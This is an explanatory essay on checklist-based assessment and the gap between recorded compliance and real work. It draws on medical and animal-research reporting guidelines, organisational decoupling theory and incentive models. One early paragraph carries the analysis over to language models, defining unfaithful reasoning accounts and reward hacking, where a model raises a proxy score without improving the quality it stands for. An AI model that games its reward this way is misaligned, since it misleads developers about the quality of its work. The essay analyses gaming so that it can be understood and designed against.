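# Checklist-based assessment and the gap between compliance and substance

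## What a checklist records and how it can part from the work

An assessment checklist is a list of items that an assessor judges one at a time as met or not met. The assessor then adds up the results or makes approval depend on them. A rubric is a set of stated criteria, with weights or levels, used to score a piece of work. The simplest kind is a weighted checklist, where each met item earns a fixed number of points. A global rating is a single overall judgement of quality that is not built up from separate items. Many checklists also require a method statement, which is a written account of how people did their work or intend to do it. Journals, regulators and universities use such instruments, and AI developers now use them to test and train language models.

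Some of the best-studied examples come from medical trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should cover. It is part of the latest version of a guideline that dates from 1996. The companion *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 minimum items for a trial's protocol, the plan that researchers write before the trial begins. A researcher who follows both guidelines therefore describes the same methods twice, in the protocol and again in the report.

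An assessor who has to compare forty trials needs the same facts about each, and free prose seldom supplies them. Hopewell and colleagues point out that without transparent reporting, readers can neither judge a trial's findings nor extract what they need for a systematic review, which gathers evidence from many trials. A checklist also catches omissions, which are common. In a representative sample of tr 2000 trials, only 21% of reports described an adequate way of producing the random sequence. The figure rose to 34% for 2006, and later studies found between 32% and about 40%. Reports are better in journals that endorse CONSORT, but this association does not prove that the checklist improved them. A written answer also makes somebody accountable. One reason for the item on who generated the random sequence is that some person or group should take responsibility for it.

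### From the work to the purpose

The item "Were outcome assessors blinded? State how." condenses two CONSORT entries, one on who was blinded and one on how. Blinding means keeping people in a trial from knowing which treatment each patient received. An outcome assessor, who judges how each patient has fared, might otherwise see more improvement in the patients who had the new treatment. Randomisation assigns patients to treatments by a chance process that nobody can predict. It stops doctors from steering particular kinds of patient towards one treatment, so the groups differ only by chance before treatment starts.

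Blinded assessment matters more in some trials than in others. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found more mixed results. Blinding made no visible difference on average when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, one study put the odds ratio in unblinded trials at 0.64 times its value in blinded ones, a sizeable exaggeration with a wide margin of error (0.43 to 0.96). This is roughly what one would expect, since an assessor's hopes can influence a pain score much more easily than a record of death. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports a similar pattern, with low certainty for comparisons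 between trials and moderate certainty for comparisons within the same trial.

Between the grading of a patient and a reader's trust in the result lie several steps:

1. **Work.** Two radiologists grade X-rays without knowing who received which treatment.
2. **Statement.** The researchers write that the radiologists had no access to the treatment list.
3. **Verdict.** A verifier, meaning the person, program or language model that decides whether each item is met, reads the sentence and marks the item as met.
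4. **Score.** Someone adds that verdict to the others, or lets the paper through because no item is missing.
5. **Purpose.** Doctors rely on the trial as a fair test of the treatment.

The substance of an assessment is the quality or conduct it is meant to secure, as distinct from the record of it. Here, the substance is an unbiased grading of patients. The verifier almost never watches the grading, and a reader who sees only the total does not see the statement either. The blank CONSORT (2025) form records even less, since the only entry beside each item is "Reported on page no." That is enough for the form's purpose. Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and that it does not prescribe correct methods. A surgeon who grades her own operations, and whose paper openly reports that nobody was blinded, has met the reporting item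 as fully as the two radiologists have. Calling a total of such ticks "quality" therefore treats a record of what was reported as a judgment of how well the work was done.

When checklist items are added into a total score, points for easy items can make up for missing important ones. *The quality of reporting of RCTs used within a postoperative pain management* covers 23 trials of pain treatment. Among the reports with overall reporting scores in the top quarter, three described a sound way of hiding upcoming treatment assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, and one described blinding.

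The blinding item is also a presence-based criterion, meaning that authors meet it by including something, and a verifier can confirm it by pointing to a sentence. Authors meet an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a claim that goes beyond the data, and a verifier can confirm this only by reading and understanding the whole paper.

The same chain applies when a language model does the work. The statement is the model's account of its reasoning, and faithfulness is the degree to which that account reflects what determined the answer. Developers can also train a model to raise the score, which makes the score a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality they want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while lowering it.

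### Where the chain breaks

A statement that satisfies a checklist item may be false or empty. Hopewell and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes write "random" when they assigned patients by alternation, hospital number or date of birth. Anyone who knows the rule can then predict the next assignment, and could hold back a frail patient until the other treatment comes up. Empty statements are easier to find. *Over 50 years of trial in Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, a survey of one psychiatric journal, counted double blinding in 61% of trials and a clear description of how the researchers carried it out and monitored it in 6.5%. *Traditional Chinese Medicine in Cancer Care* found 63 studies that reported blinding, 23 of which used only the word and didn't indicate who was blinded. Those 23 studies may have blinded carefully or not at all. An author short of time has a strong incentive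 to write the word anyway, because that takes less work than arranging a second team of radiologists.

The verifier may also credit something that is missing from the work. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...*, picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish the checklists their authors submit. Six of the papers needed a specialised version of the checklist, and none of them had used it. For the other six, Blanco and colleagues compared the authors' entries on six core items with the published text, and only one paper matched on all six. In one case the authors had claimed the item on concealing the assignment sequence, but their paper said only that someone picked a card blindly for each participant. The authors were checking their own work, and the editors and reviewers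 who came after them let the claim stand, perhaps "falsely reassured", as Blanco and colleagues suggest, by a completed form. Twelve papers is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a submitted checklist guarantees anything.

Work can also be poor even when every checklist item is truly met. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* mentions a trial of zinc for the common cold in which blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste and aftertaste. Patients who rate their own symptoms are the outcome assessors, and they are no longer blinded if they can identify the lozenge by its taste. A report of such a trial could describe its placebo truthfully, and a careful verifier could rightly mark the item as met, but doctors would still be relying on a biased comparison.

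### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) examined the same gap in schools, hospitals and agencies, which keep elaborate formal procedures that do little to govern daily work. They argued that, besides the usual explanation that procedures coordinate work, organisations also adopt procedures that society regards as proper. Doing so brings them legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the procedures help. But general rules often suit particular cases badly. A mandated curriculum may be wrong for the pupils in the room, and rules from different sources can contradict each other. Close inspection would only make "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency" public, so the organisation keeps the formal structure for show and lets its staff work as circumstances require.

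Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. The term now covers any lasting gap between what an organisation formally declares or records and what it does or achieves. In their account, the gap persists mostly because of trust. Colleagues assume that others are doing their jobs, inspections become ceremonial, and accrediting bodies and boards of trustees accept the records at face value. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. Nobody can inspect a high school graduate the way a customer inspects a car, for example. This matters for checklists because assessors tend to ask about procedure where they cannot easily see quality. The paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not measure how often decoupling occurs.

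Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish policy-practice decoupling, in which people do not carry out the declared procedure, from means-ends decoupling, in which they carry it out but it does not serve its purpose. They argue that the second kind has become more common and more consequential than the first, as demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies state. They list three costs: more complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources that drift away from core goals. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed 60 articles and kept the same division. Their example of policy-practice decoupling is companies that adopted share buy-back programmes under outside pressure and then carried them out to very different degrees. For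 means-ends decoupling, they cite a research consortium whose partners put substantial resources into a joint project and still missed its goal. This single failure is a weaker illustration of a lasting gap than it looks, since projects also fail through bad luck.

If researchers declare that their assessors were blinded but the assessors saw the treatment list, that is policy-practice decoupling. The zinc trial is means-ends decoupling, at least if researchers keep using the same placebo. A verifier's unearned tick is harder to classify. It lets an existing gap between what the researchers declared and what they did persist, much as Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial inspectors do. A journal also has a policy-practice gap if it announces that its editors check every form when nobody reads them. Nobody can classify a bare "double-blind" before finding out what the assessors knew.

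Stricter inspection may force researchers to carry out the blinding they declare, but it won't stop participants from recognizing zinc by its taste. Jabbouri and colleagues go further and describe how monitoring can lead from policy-practice decoupling to means-ends decoupling. Michael Power's phrase "the audit society" reflects a similar worry.

### Four explanations for a misleading record

Box-ticking is completing the items of an assessment for the sake of the record, without the conduct or thought they stand for. A researcher is box-ticking if they paste last year's sentence about blinding into this year's paper without asking whether it describes this year's trial, even if the sentence happens to be true. It becomes fraud if the researcher knows that the assessors saw the treatment list and writes that they did not, in order to deceive. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the good faith on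 which decoupled organisations run is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may even be the best way to get real effort out of people under awkward rules. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons. Where no one coordinated the response across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could simply emerge, so a gap by itself is poor evidence of anyone's intentions.

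An honest misunderstanding can look the same on a form. The older CONSORT item on blinding began with "If done", and Blanco and colleagues suspected that researchers who ran unblinded trials took this to mean they had nothing to report. They recommended cutting the phrase, and the 2025 item on who was blinded no longer has it. Blanco and colleagues also found researchers using "random" in its everyday sense, to describe a nurse who "randomly opened" an envelope.

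Good work can also go unreported. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared the published reports of 56 trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, an American cancer research network, with the trials' protocols. All 56 trials had adequately concealed the assignment sequence, but only 42% of the papers mentioned it. Handoll (2004), in *Quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines*, replied that an established, motivated and informed group is likely to run its trials well, so the finding may not apply to other fields. Even so, assessors cannot conclude from a missing description alone that a step was skipped. *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise*, a review in which half of the studies did not specify any concealment, treats this as a reason to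 withhold confidence, not as proof of bad practice.

### What a study has to measure

To show decoupling, a study has to measure the record and the conduct independently. Few studies do this. Blanco and colleagues compared a checklist with a paper, but both are records. Soares and colleagues came closer by using the protocols, but a protocol is a plan that staff may not follow.

To check the blinding item against what happened in the trial, a researcher would have to watch the grading, find out who could open the treatment list, or ask the assessors to guess each patient's treatment. Guesses that are correct well above chance suggest that the blinding failed, though assessors can also recognize a very effective treatment from the patients' recovery. Whoever judges the conduct should not know the paper's claims, because they could bias the judgment, just as knowing the treatment could bias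 an outcome assessor.

The comparison also has to be made case by case. Suppose that 60 of 100 trials report blinded assessors and that 60 actually had them. The totals match, but 20 of the reports could be false, and another 20 trials could have used blinded assessors without reporting it. The record would then be misleading about 40 of the 100 trials.

To detect means-ends decoupling, researchers also need to measure whether the conduct achieved its purpose, which in this example means checking whether the blinded assessors' gradings were free of bias. A researcher who wants to show that a checklist caused a gap also needs to know how wide the gap was without one.

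## Why effort moves to what the checklist rewards

Meyer and Rowan attributed the gap between record and conduct to what organisations need from the outside world. Economists arrive at a similar gap by starting with just one worker, who has limited time, and an employer who sees only part of what the worker does. Their models leave out much of human behaviour, but they show exactly when rewarding one thing damages another.

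### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested basic skills. The supporters would have the better case if teaching were a single task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker with several tasks.

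In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the personal cost depends on the whole combination. The employer benefits from all the tasks but sees only imprecise signals of some of them, and pays a wage that rises in a straight line with those signals. The worker picks the efforts that give the best balance of pay and cost. Suppose the school can measure basic skills and cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. If the best arrangement has the teacher doing some of both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

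α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome effort on one task makes the other. The denominator accounts for risk through r, the teacher's dislike of uncertain income, and σ₁², the imprecision of the test.

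The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that one more unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. With a perfectly precise test, the denominator of the bonus formula is 1, so the best bonus equals the value of the basic skills gained minus the value of the thinking skills lost. Suppose one more unit of either kind of teaching is worth 10. If a unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero. But if practice in basic skills makes higher-order teaching easier, so that each unit adds half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 15. The two sides in the dispute therefore disagree about the sign of C₁₂, which is an empirical question about teaching.

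Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and the job is worthless without some care. If the builder can shift attention freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if he does not mind risk, because any bonus would lead him to focus entirely on the deadline. This result assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, since otherwise a fixed wage would get no work done.

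Like the bonus, a tick rewards the work an item covers, and whether it harms the rest of the work depends on whether the two compete. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Writers usually trace the popular wording to Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on audit in British universities. The law is too strong as a universal claim, since a target can improve both the work it covers and the rest when they help each other.

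People can also raise their score on a measure without doing the task it measures. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils the answers to statewide tests of basic skills so that her own performance rating would improve. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and 6,500 calls to donors, found that paying workers according to their performance relative to each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues.

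### When doing the work beats claiming it

A researcher who faces the item on blinded outcome assessors can blind them and report it, claim to have blinded them without doing so, or leave the item blank. The tick is worth b to the researcher. Blinding the assessors and reporting it takes effort worth c_do, and writing the claim alone takes effort worth c_say. The verifier catches a false claim with probability v, in which case the researcher loses the tick and incurs a penalty P, such as a rejected paper. For now, we assume that the verifier accepts every true claim and that the researcher cares about nothing else.

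Doing the work then brings b − c_do. Claiming it brings (1 − v)b − vP − c_say, which is the same as b − v(b + P) − c_say. Doing is at least as good as claiming if

v ≥ (c_do − c_say) / (b + P)

The numerator is what the researcher saves by not blinding anyone, and the denominator is what a caught researcher loses. With b = 4, c_do = 3 and c_say = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 when P = 6 and 0.625 when P = 0. A journal that merely withdraws the tick has to catch five false claims in eight, whereas a journal with a substantial penalty needs to catch only one in four. The payoffs with P = 6 look like this:

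| Choice | Payoff if v = 0.1 | Payoff if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind the assessors and say so | 1 | 1 |
| Say so without doing it | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Leave the item blank | 0 | 0 |

v may be close to zero even when a verifier reads every form, if the verifier has only the author's sentence to go on, so v is not the share of forms that somebody checks. Verifiers also have their own incentives, which is why economists have run a randomised trial of how auditors' incentives affect their reports.

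Journals can lower the threshold by asking for detail, such as who kept the treatment list and where, but only if inventing the detail takes more effort than reporting it. If the detail adds 0.5 to an honest researcher's effort and 1.5 to that of someone inventing it, the saving from faking falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and with P = 6 the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.15. Asking for detail achieves very little when a researcher can copy a convincing paragraph from last year's paper with almost no effort.

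Doing the work must also be at least as good as leaving the item blank, which requires b ≥ c_do. Suppose a small clinic would have to hire an outside radiologist, making c_do 9. Blinding is then not worthwhile for a tick worth 4, however often claims are checked. With P = 6, the clinic gains from a false claim if v is below 0.35, and above that it does best to leave the item blank. Stricter checking makes the record more truthful in this case, but it doesn't change how the X-rays are graded.

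A quality that no item lists, such as the patience to ask patients about unexpected side effects, takes the researcher time but earns no tick, so its reward from the assessment is zero at every v. Better checking cannot bring this quality back, because v multiplies only b + P, the stakes attached to a listed item. It may even drive the quality out by leaving less time for it. If a researcher has five hours and fakes the blinding in half an hour, four and a half hours are left for talking to patients. Once checking makes it worthwhile to do the blinding properly, which takes three hours, only two are left.

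### Scoring rules that make real effort pay

An assessor who can't see effort directly can still choose how to weight what it produces. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a scoring rule can get people to put their effort where the assessor wants it.

In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The assessor sees only features, such as a test score, which depend on effort through

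F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

Here x_j is the effort spent on action j, and the nonnegative number α_ji is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i. Each function f_i is smooth and nonnegative, always rises with effort and never has increasing returns. The person knows the scoring rule and chooses the effort that maximises the score. The assessor knows how every action affects every feature and uses a monotone rule, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase raises it.

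The paper's main example is a course with a test and homework. Studying helps with both, cheating helps only with the test, and copying answers helps only with the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating or copying raises a single mark faster, but matching an hour of study on both takes 40 minutes of each, so studying is the faster way to raise both marks. The teacher can therefore encourage studying by choosing how to weight the test and homework. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best strategy whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 70%, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 2.1.

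If an hour of study instead adds only 1 to each mark, the student can get the same gain from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further. No monotone rule can then get the student to study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this comparison into a general test. For each action, they compute κ, the smallest total effort on any mix of actions that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of effort on that action. κ cannot exceed 1, because an action can always replace itself. If κ is below 1, no monotone rule will induce any effort on the action. If κ equals 1, some linear rule (a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights) makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on that action. A version of the test covers combinations of actions.

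Their main theorem is that a linear rule can induce a given division of effort exactly when some monotone rule can. A rule induces a division if that division is one of the person's best responses, even if others are equally good. When a division can be induced, linear rules can also induce every other division that uses only the same actions. An efficient algorithm finds suitable weights or shows that none exist. The right weights depend on the size of the effort budget and the shape of the functions f_i, but whether a division can be induced does not.

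A cleverer formula is therefore unlikely to fix a badly chosen set of criteria. A minimum mark on every criterion, or a bonus for balanced performance, is still a monotone rule. If κ is below 1, the assessor has to change what the features measure. For example, adding an oral examination in which neither cheating nor copying helps brings κ for studying back to 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of keeping the rule secret instead, because people can infer it from past decisions and insiders gain an unfair advantage.

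The theorem fits a rubric with graded marks better than a list of ticks, because credit for a tick jumps from none to full instead of rising smoothly with effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan also leave open what happens when the result is only pass or fail, and when people differ in how productive their studying or cheating is. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions, more general costs of effort, and people who are unsure of the rule or of what their effort will achieve.

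### Telling improvement from gaming

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the assessor already knows which kinds of effort are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that this is causal knowledge and ask whether an assessor could do without it. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions raises skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers only tend to contribute more, it produces more contributions and no more skill. Records of past applicants might not show which is the case.

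Let Y be the quality the assessor wants. People respond to a scoring rule f by changing their features, each weighing the benefit of a better result against the effort or expense of the change. Miller and colleagues define the improvement I(f) as the average of Y after people have responded minus the average before. The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Since I(f) is an average, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if some applicants only polish their résumés. A rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, which departs slightly from the usual meaning of the word.

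Rewarding a feature can improve the quality assessors want even when the feature does not cause that quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y, the wanted quality, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people will raise X too, and Y will rise with it. Similarly, the sentence "the assessors were blinded" does not affect how an X-ray is graded, but rewarding it can still lead to blinding if v is high enough to make honest work the better way to earn the tick.

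Their main theorem concerns a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose we know which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Suppose we also have a procedure that takes the joint distribution of the variables and the effort needed to change them, and either finds a rule with I(f) above zero or correctly reports that none exists. We can then work out the direction of every arrow by using the procedure once per connection.

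The proof takes a connected pair of variables, V and W, treats W as the desired quality, and sets the difficulty of changing each variable so that people can change only V. If the procedure finds a rule that works, V causes W. If it reports failure, W causes V. The theorem assumes that the variables are bounded, that people respond optimally or nearly so, and that wherever V causes W, some change to V, chosen in light of the other variables, raises W on average.

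In general, observational data cannot establish the direction of causation, so they are not enough to design good incentives. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for constructing cost functions that rise with the size of a person's improvement. They add that these are "not hardness results per se", because an assessor can obtain causal knowledge, for instance by experiment. A correlation between a checklist item and good work is therefore a poor reason to reward the item. For example, careful researchers may report blinding more often than careless ones, but a journal cannot predict from this alone what will happen when it makes the report compulsory.

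### Where the models fit badly

The threshold above applies to a researcher who doesn't mind lying. If a false claim also brings shame or lost self-respect, measured by m, the condition for doing the work becomes v ≥ (c_do − c_say − m)/(b + P). In the earlier example, an m of 2.5 lowers the threshold to zero, so the researcher does the work even if nobody ever checks. Professional pride can also lead a researcher to maintain a quality that no checklist item covers, if they value that quality more than the time it takes.

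Many people do seem to have such an m. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied the monitoring of call-centre staff to test the theory that employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever they benefit from it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the study covered 768 employees who phoned people to ask for donations. A significant fraction behaved as the theory predicts, but a substantial share did not respond to the change in monitoring. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, attribute this to a belief that workers ought to behave properly. A single threshold for a whole workforce is therefore misleading, since some people need no checking and others need a lot.

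Checking may also reduce m. Suppose a researcher has an m of 2. With P = 6, the threshold is 0.05, so the researcher behaves honestly when v is 0.1. If inspections that the researcher resents raise v to 0.15 but cut m to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.2, which is above v, and faking becomes the better option. Whether inspection has this effect is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with how people see the inspector.

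A researcher who thinks "random" describes a nurse picking up any envelope believes the claim is true, so the prospect of a penalty will not change what they do, though clearer wording or training might. Verifiers can also be wrong. If a verifier rejects a true claim with probability e, and the honest researcher then suffers the same loss as a liar, the condition becomes v − e ≥ (c_do − c_say)/(b + P). With e = 0.1 and P = 6, the verifier has to catch 35% of false claims, up from 25%. The honest researcher's payoff also falls from 1 to 0, the same as for leaving the item blank. Doubling the penalty to 12 lowers that payoff to −0.6, so the value of a heavy penalty depends on how well the verifier can tell true claims from false ones.

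Some checklists mainly remind people of steps they already want to take. The models represent this, if at all, as a fall in c_do. In *Checklists and Worker Behavior*, Jackson and Schneider (2015) gave checklists to car mechanics and monitored their use. The firm's revenue was 20% higher during the experiment, as large an effect as raising the mechanics' commission by a tenth. Jackson and Schneider think the lists worked both as a memory aid and as a form of monitoring, yet the mechanics did not use them unless the firm checked directly. The Smith School of Business mentions only three repair shops, and higher revenue for a garage does not always benefit the car owner.

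In *Promoting Best Practices in a Multitask Workplace*, Schneider describes later field experiments in which weak incentives to use checklists during inspections gave much better results than strong ones. Strong incentives crowded out time for repairs. This is close to what one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom, but the experiments also show that a small reward for the measured task can still do a lot of good.

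Friebel and colleagues tested the opposite intervention, removing checklists. A German bakery chain with 145 shops had its staff record, among many other things, when bread left the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. After surveying workers and managers, the firm removed two unpopular checklists from a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose by 2.7%, with no measurable increase in waste and theft and no fall in the scores given by undercover shoppers. Friebel and colleagues found little sign that the time staff got back explained the gain. Workers' trust and commitment increased, which fits the idea of a falling m better than it fits competition for hours.

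The effects varied widely around the average. Before the experiment, regional managers predicted which shops would benefit. Sales rose by 5% in those shops and did not change in the rest. Fewer shop managers quit, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they had relied on the checklists for structure. The overall estimates are somewhat imprecise, and the study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. After the experiment, the firm abolished the checklist that staff found demeaning across all its shops, and brought back the other because it helped staff coordinate production.

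## Whether required method statements match what researchers did

The bakery chain learned what effect its checklists had by removing them from randomly chosen shops. A journal can run the reverse experiment by requiring a checklist for some manuscripts and not others, then comparing the papers. This shows whether the requirement gets authors to include the method statements, but not whether the statements are true, because editors see only the manuscript. To check whether they are true, researchers have telephoned authors, read protocols and searched public trial registries.

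### A randomised trial of a checklist

ARRIVE is a reporting guideline for experiments on live animals, much as CONSORT is for trials on patients. It was published in 2010 and has 20 items, divided into 38 subitems that range from the wording of the title to the animals' food. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a journal requires authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*. They randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a large online journal, between March and June 2015. For 845 of them, the journal emailed the authors to say that the manuscript could not proceed until they had completed the checklist, giving the page where they addressed each item. The other 844 went through the usual process, in which the journal encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE but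 did not require the checklist. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that an experiment was under way.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Its staff removed the completed checklists from the files so assessors could not tell the groups apart. Two trained assessors then scored each paper on a hundred questions derived from ARRIVE, and a third settled their disagreements. No paper in either group met all 38 subitems. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

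The finding that no paper in either group complied fully is less decisive than it sounds. Only one of the 672 papers adequately reported a single subitem, the animals' characteristics and health status, so at most one paper could have complied fully, whatever effect the checklist had on the other 37 subitems. The results for individual subitems are more informative, and only the reporting of husbandry, such as lighting, temperature and food, clearly improved. The share of papers describing it was 52.1% in the control group and 74.1% in the checklist group.

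The study may have missed smaller effects, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem. In an exploratory comparison without significance tests, 29.1% of control papers and 41.5% of checklist papers stated whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random. A sample size calculation, done in advance to determine how many animals an experiment needs, was reported in 3.5% of control papers and 7.6% of checklist papers. The figures for blinded outcome assessment were nearly the same, at 18.8% and 19.2%.

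The timing of the request probably explains part of this pattern. Authors received the form after their experiments were over, as they do with the checklists at machine learning conferences. They could still look up the lighting schedule and add a sentence about it, but they could not go back and blind anyone. The experiments should therefore have been conducted similarly in the two groups, and any difference between the papers is a difference in writing. Some of the extra statements about random assignment may have come from authors who had randomised but forgotten to mention it, some from authors admitting that they had not, and some from authors who made it up, but the trial cannot distinguish between these cases.

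The journal let manuscripts proceed if authors ignored two requests for the form, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group never had one. Leaving those papers out made little difference to the results, so missing forms do not explain the weak effect. A likelier explanation is that nobody at the journal compared completed forms with the manuscripts, so v, the probability that a verifier catches a false claim, such as a wrong page number, was close to zero. The requirement still added time, as manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of 9 days in the editorial office, including the wait for authors to respond, compared with 6 days for the others.

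### A stricter checklist at the Nature journals

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring a checklist for life-science papers. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, compared 223 articles submitted before the change with 225 submitted after it. The group also matched each article with one on a similar topic from another publisher. Its main measure was whether a paper on animals reported all four of these items: randomisation, blinding, the sample size calculation, and whether any animals were excluded from the analysis. None of the 203 animal papers submitted before the change reported all four, compared with 31 of 181 (about 17%) submitted afterwards. In other publishers' journals, the count was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

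Hair and colleagues counted the same four measures at PLOS ONE, which makes it possible to set the two studies side by side.

| | PLOS ONE | Nature journals |
|---|---|---|
| When authors completed the form | On submission | During revision |
| Length of the form | 38 subitems | 10 items |
| Basis of comparison | Manuscripts randomised to two groups | Earlier papers, and matched papers elsewhere |
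| All four measures reported, without the checklist | 5 of 340 | 0 of 203 |
| All four measures reported, with the checklist | 3 of 332 | 31 of 181 |

The most obvious explanation for the difference is enforcement. The Nature journals made the form mandatory and asked for it after inviting a revision, when authors had a strong reason to comply. Hair and colleagues suspect that their own checklist failed because nobody checked it, and they cite earlier evidence that reporting improves when somebody assesses it during peer review. They also favour shorter lists. But the NPQIP group never saw the completed forms, and its comparison does not measure how closely editors read them. The two journals also differed in the length of the form, when authors received it and the kind of paper they publish, so the effects of these differences cannot be separated.

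The Nature study is also weaker as evidence of cause. The flat results at other publishers make a general trend an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out other changes at the Nature journals in the same years. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared papers from 2013 and 2015 in *Nature* and *Cell*, a rival journal, and linked the checklist to better reporting overall, but not on every point. Papers became more likely to state the sex of the animals over the period, but the change was not significant in either journal alone, so Han and colleagues doubted that the checklist alone was responsible.

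The 31 compliant papers could include some that openly admitted to no randomisation and no blinding, because the NPQIP assessors counted a paper as compliant if it stated whether outcome assessors were blinded, even if they were not. This is the right way to score reporting. An author who can get the tick by admitting the truth gains nothing from lying, as long as reviewers don't hold the admission against the paper. With the earlier figures (a tick worth 4, effort of 3 for blinding and 0.5 for writing a sentence, a penalty of 6 and a 10% chance of being caught), a false claim brings 2.5, an honest admission 3.5, and actually blinding the assessors only 1. The scoring rule makes the record more truthful, but researchers need some other incentive to blind their assessors.

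### Endorsing a guideline and claiming to follow it

Most journals that support ARRIVE only mention it in their instructions to authors, which is less than PLOS ONE did in its trial. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, examined 236 papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia from five journals that supported the guideline and two that did not. In 2015, the average paper fully reported 60.5% of the items in the supporting journals and 60.2% in the others. Reporting had improved slightly since 2009 in both groups, if anything more in the journals that never mentioned ARRIVE, though chance could explain that difference. Seven journals in one specialised field is a small sample, but if endorsement alone had a large effect, it would probably have shown up.

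Public criticism seems to do little better. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* did badly in a 2016 audit, and its publisher rewrote the instructions to authors that year and again in 2018. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* covers 580 papers from the journal published in 2019 and 2020. Several practices had stayed the same or become worse, and 40% of the papers did not define their threshold for statistical significance.

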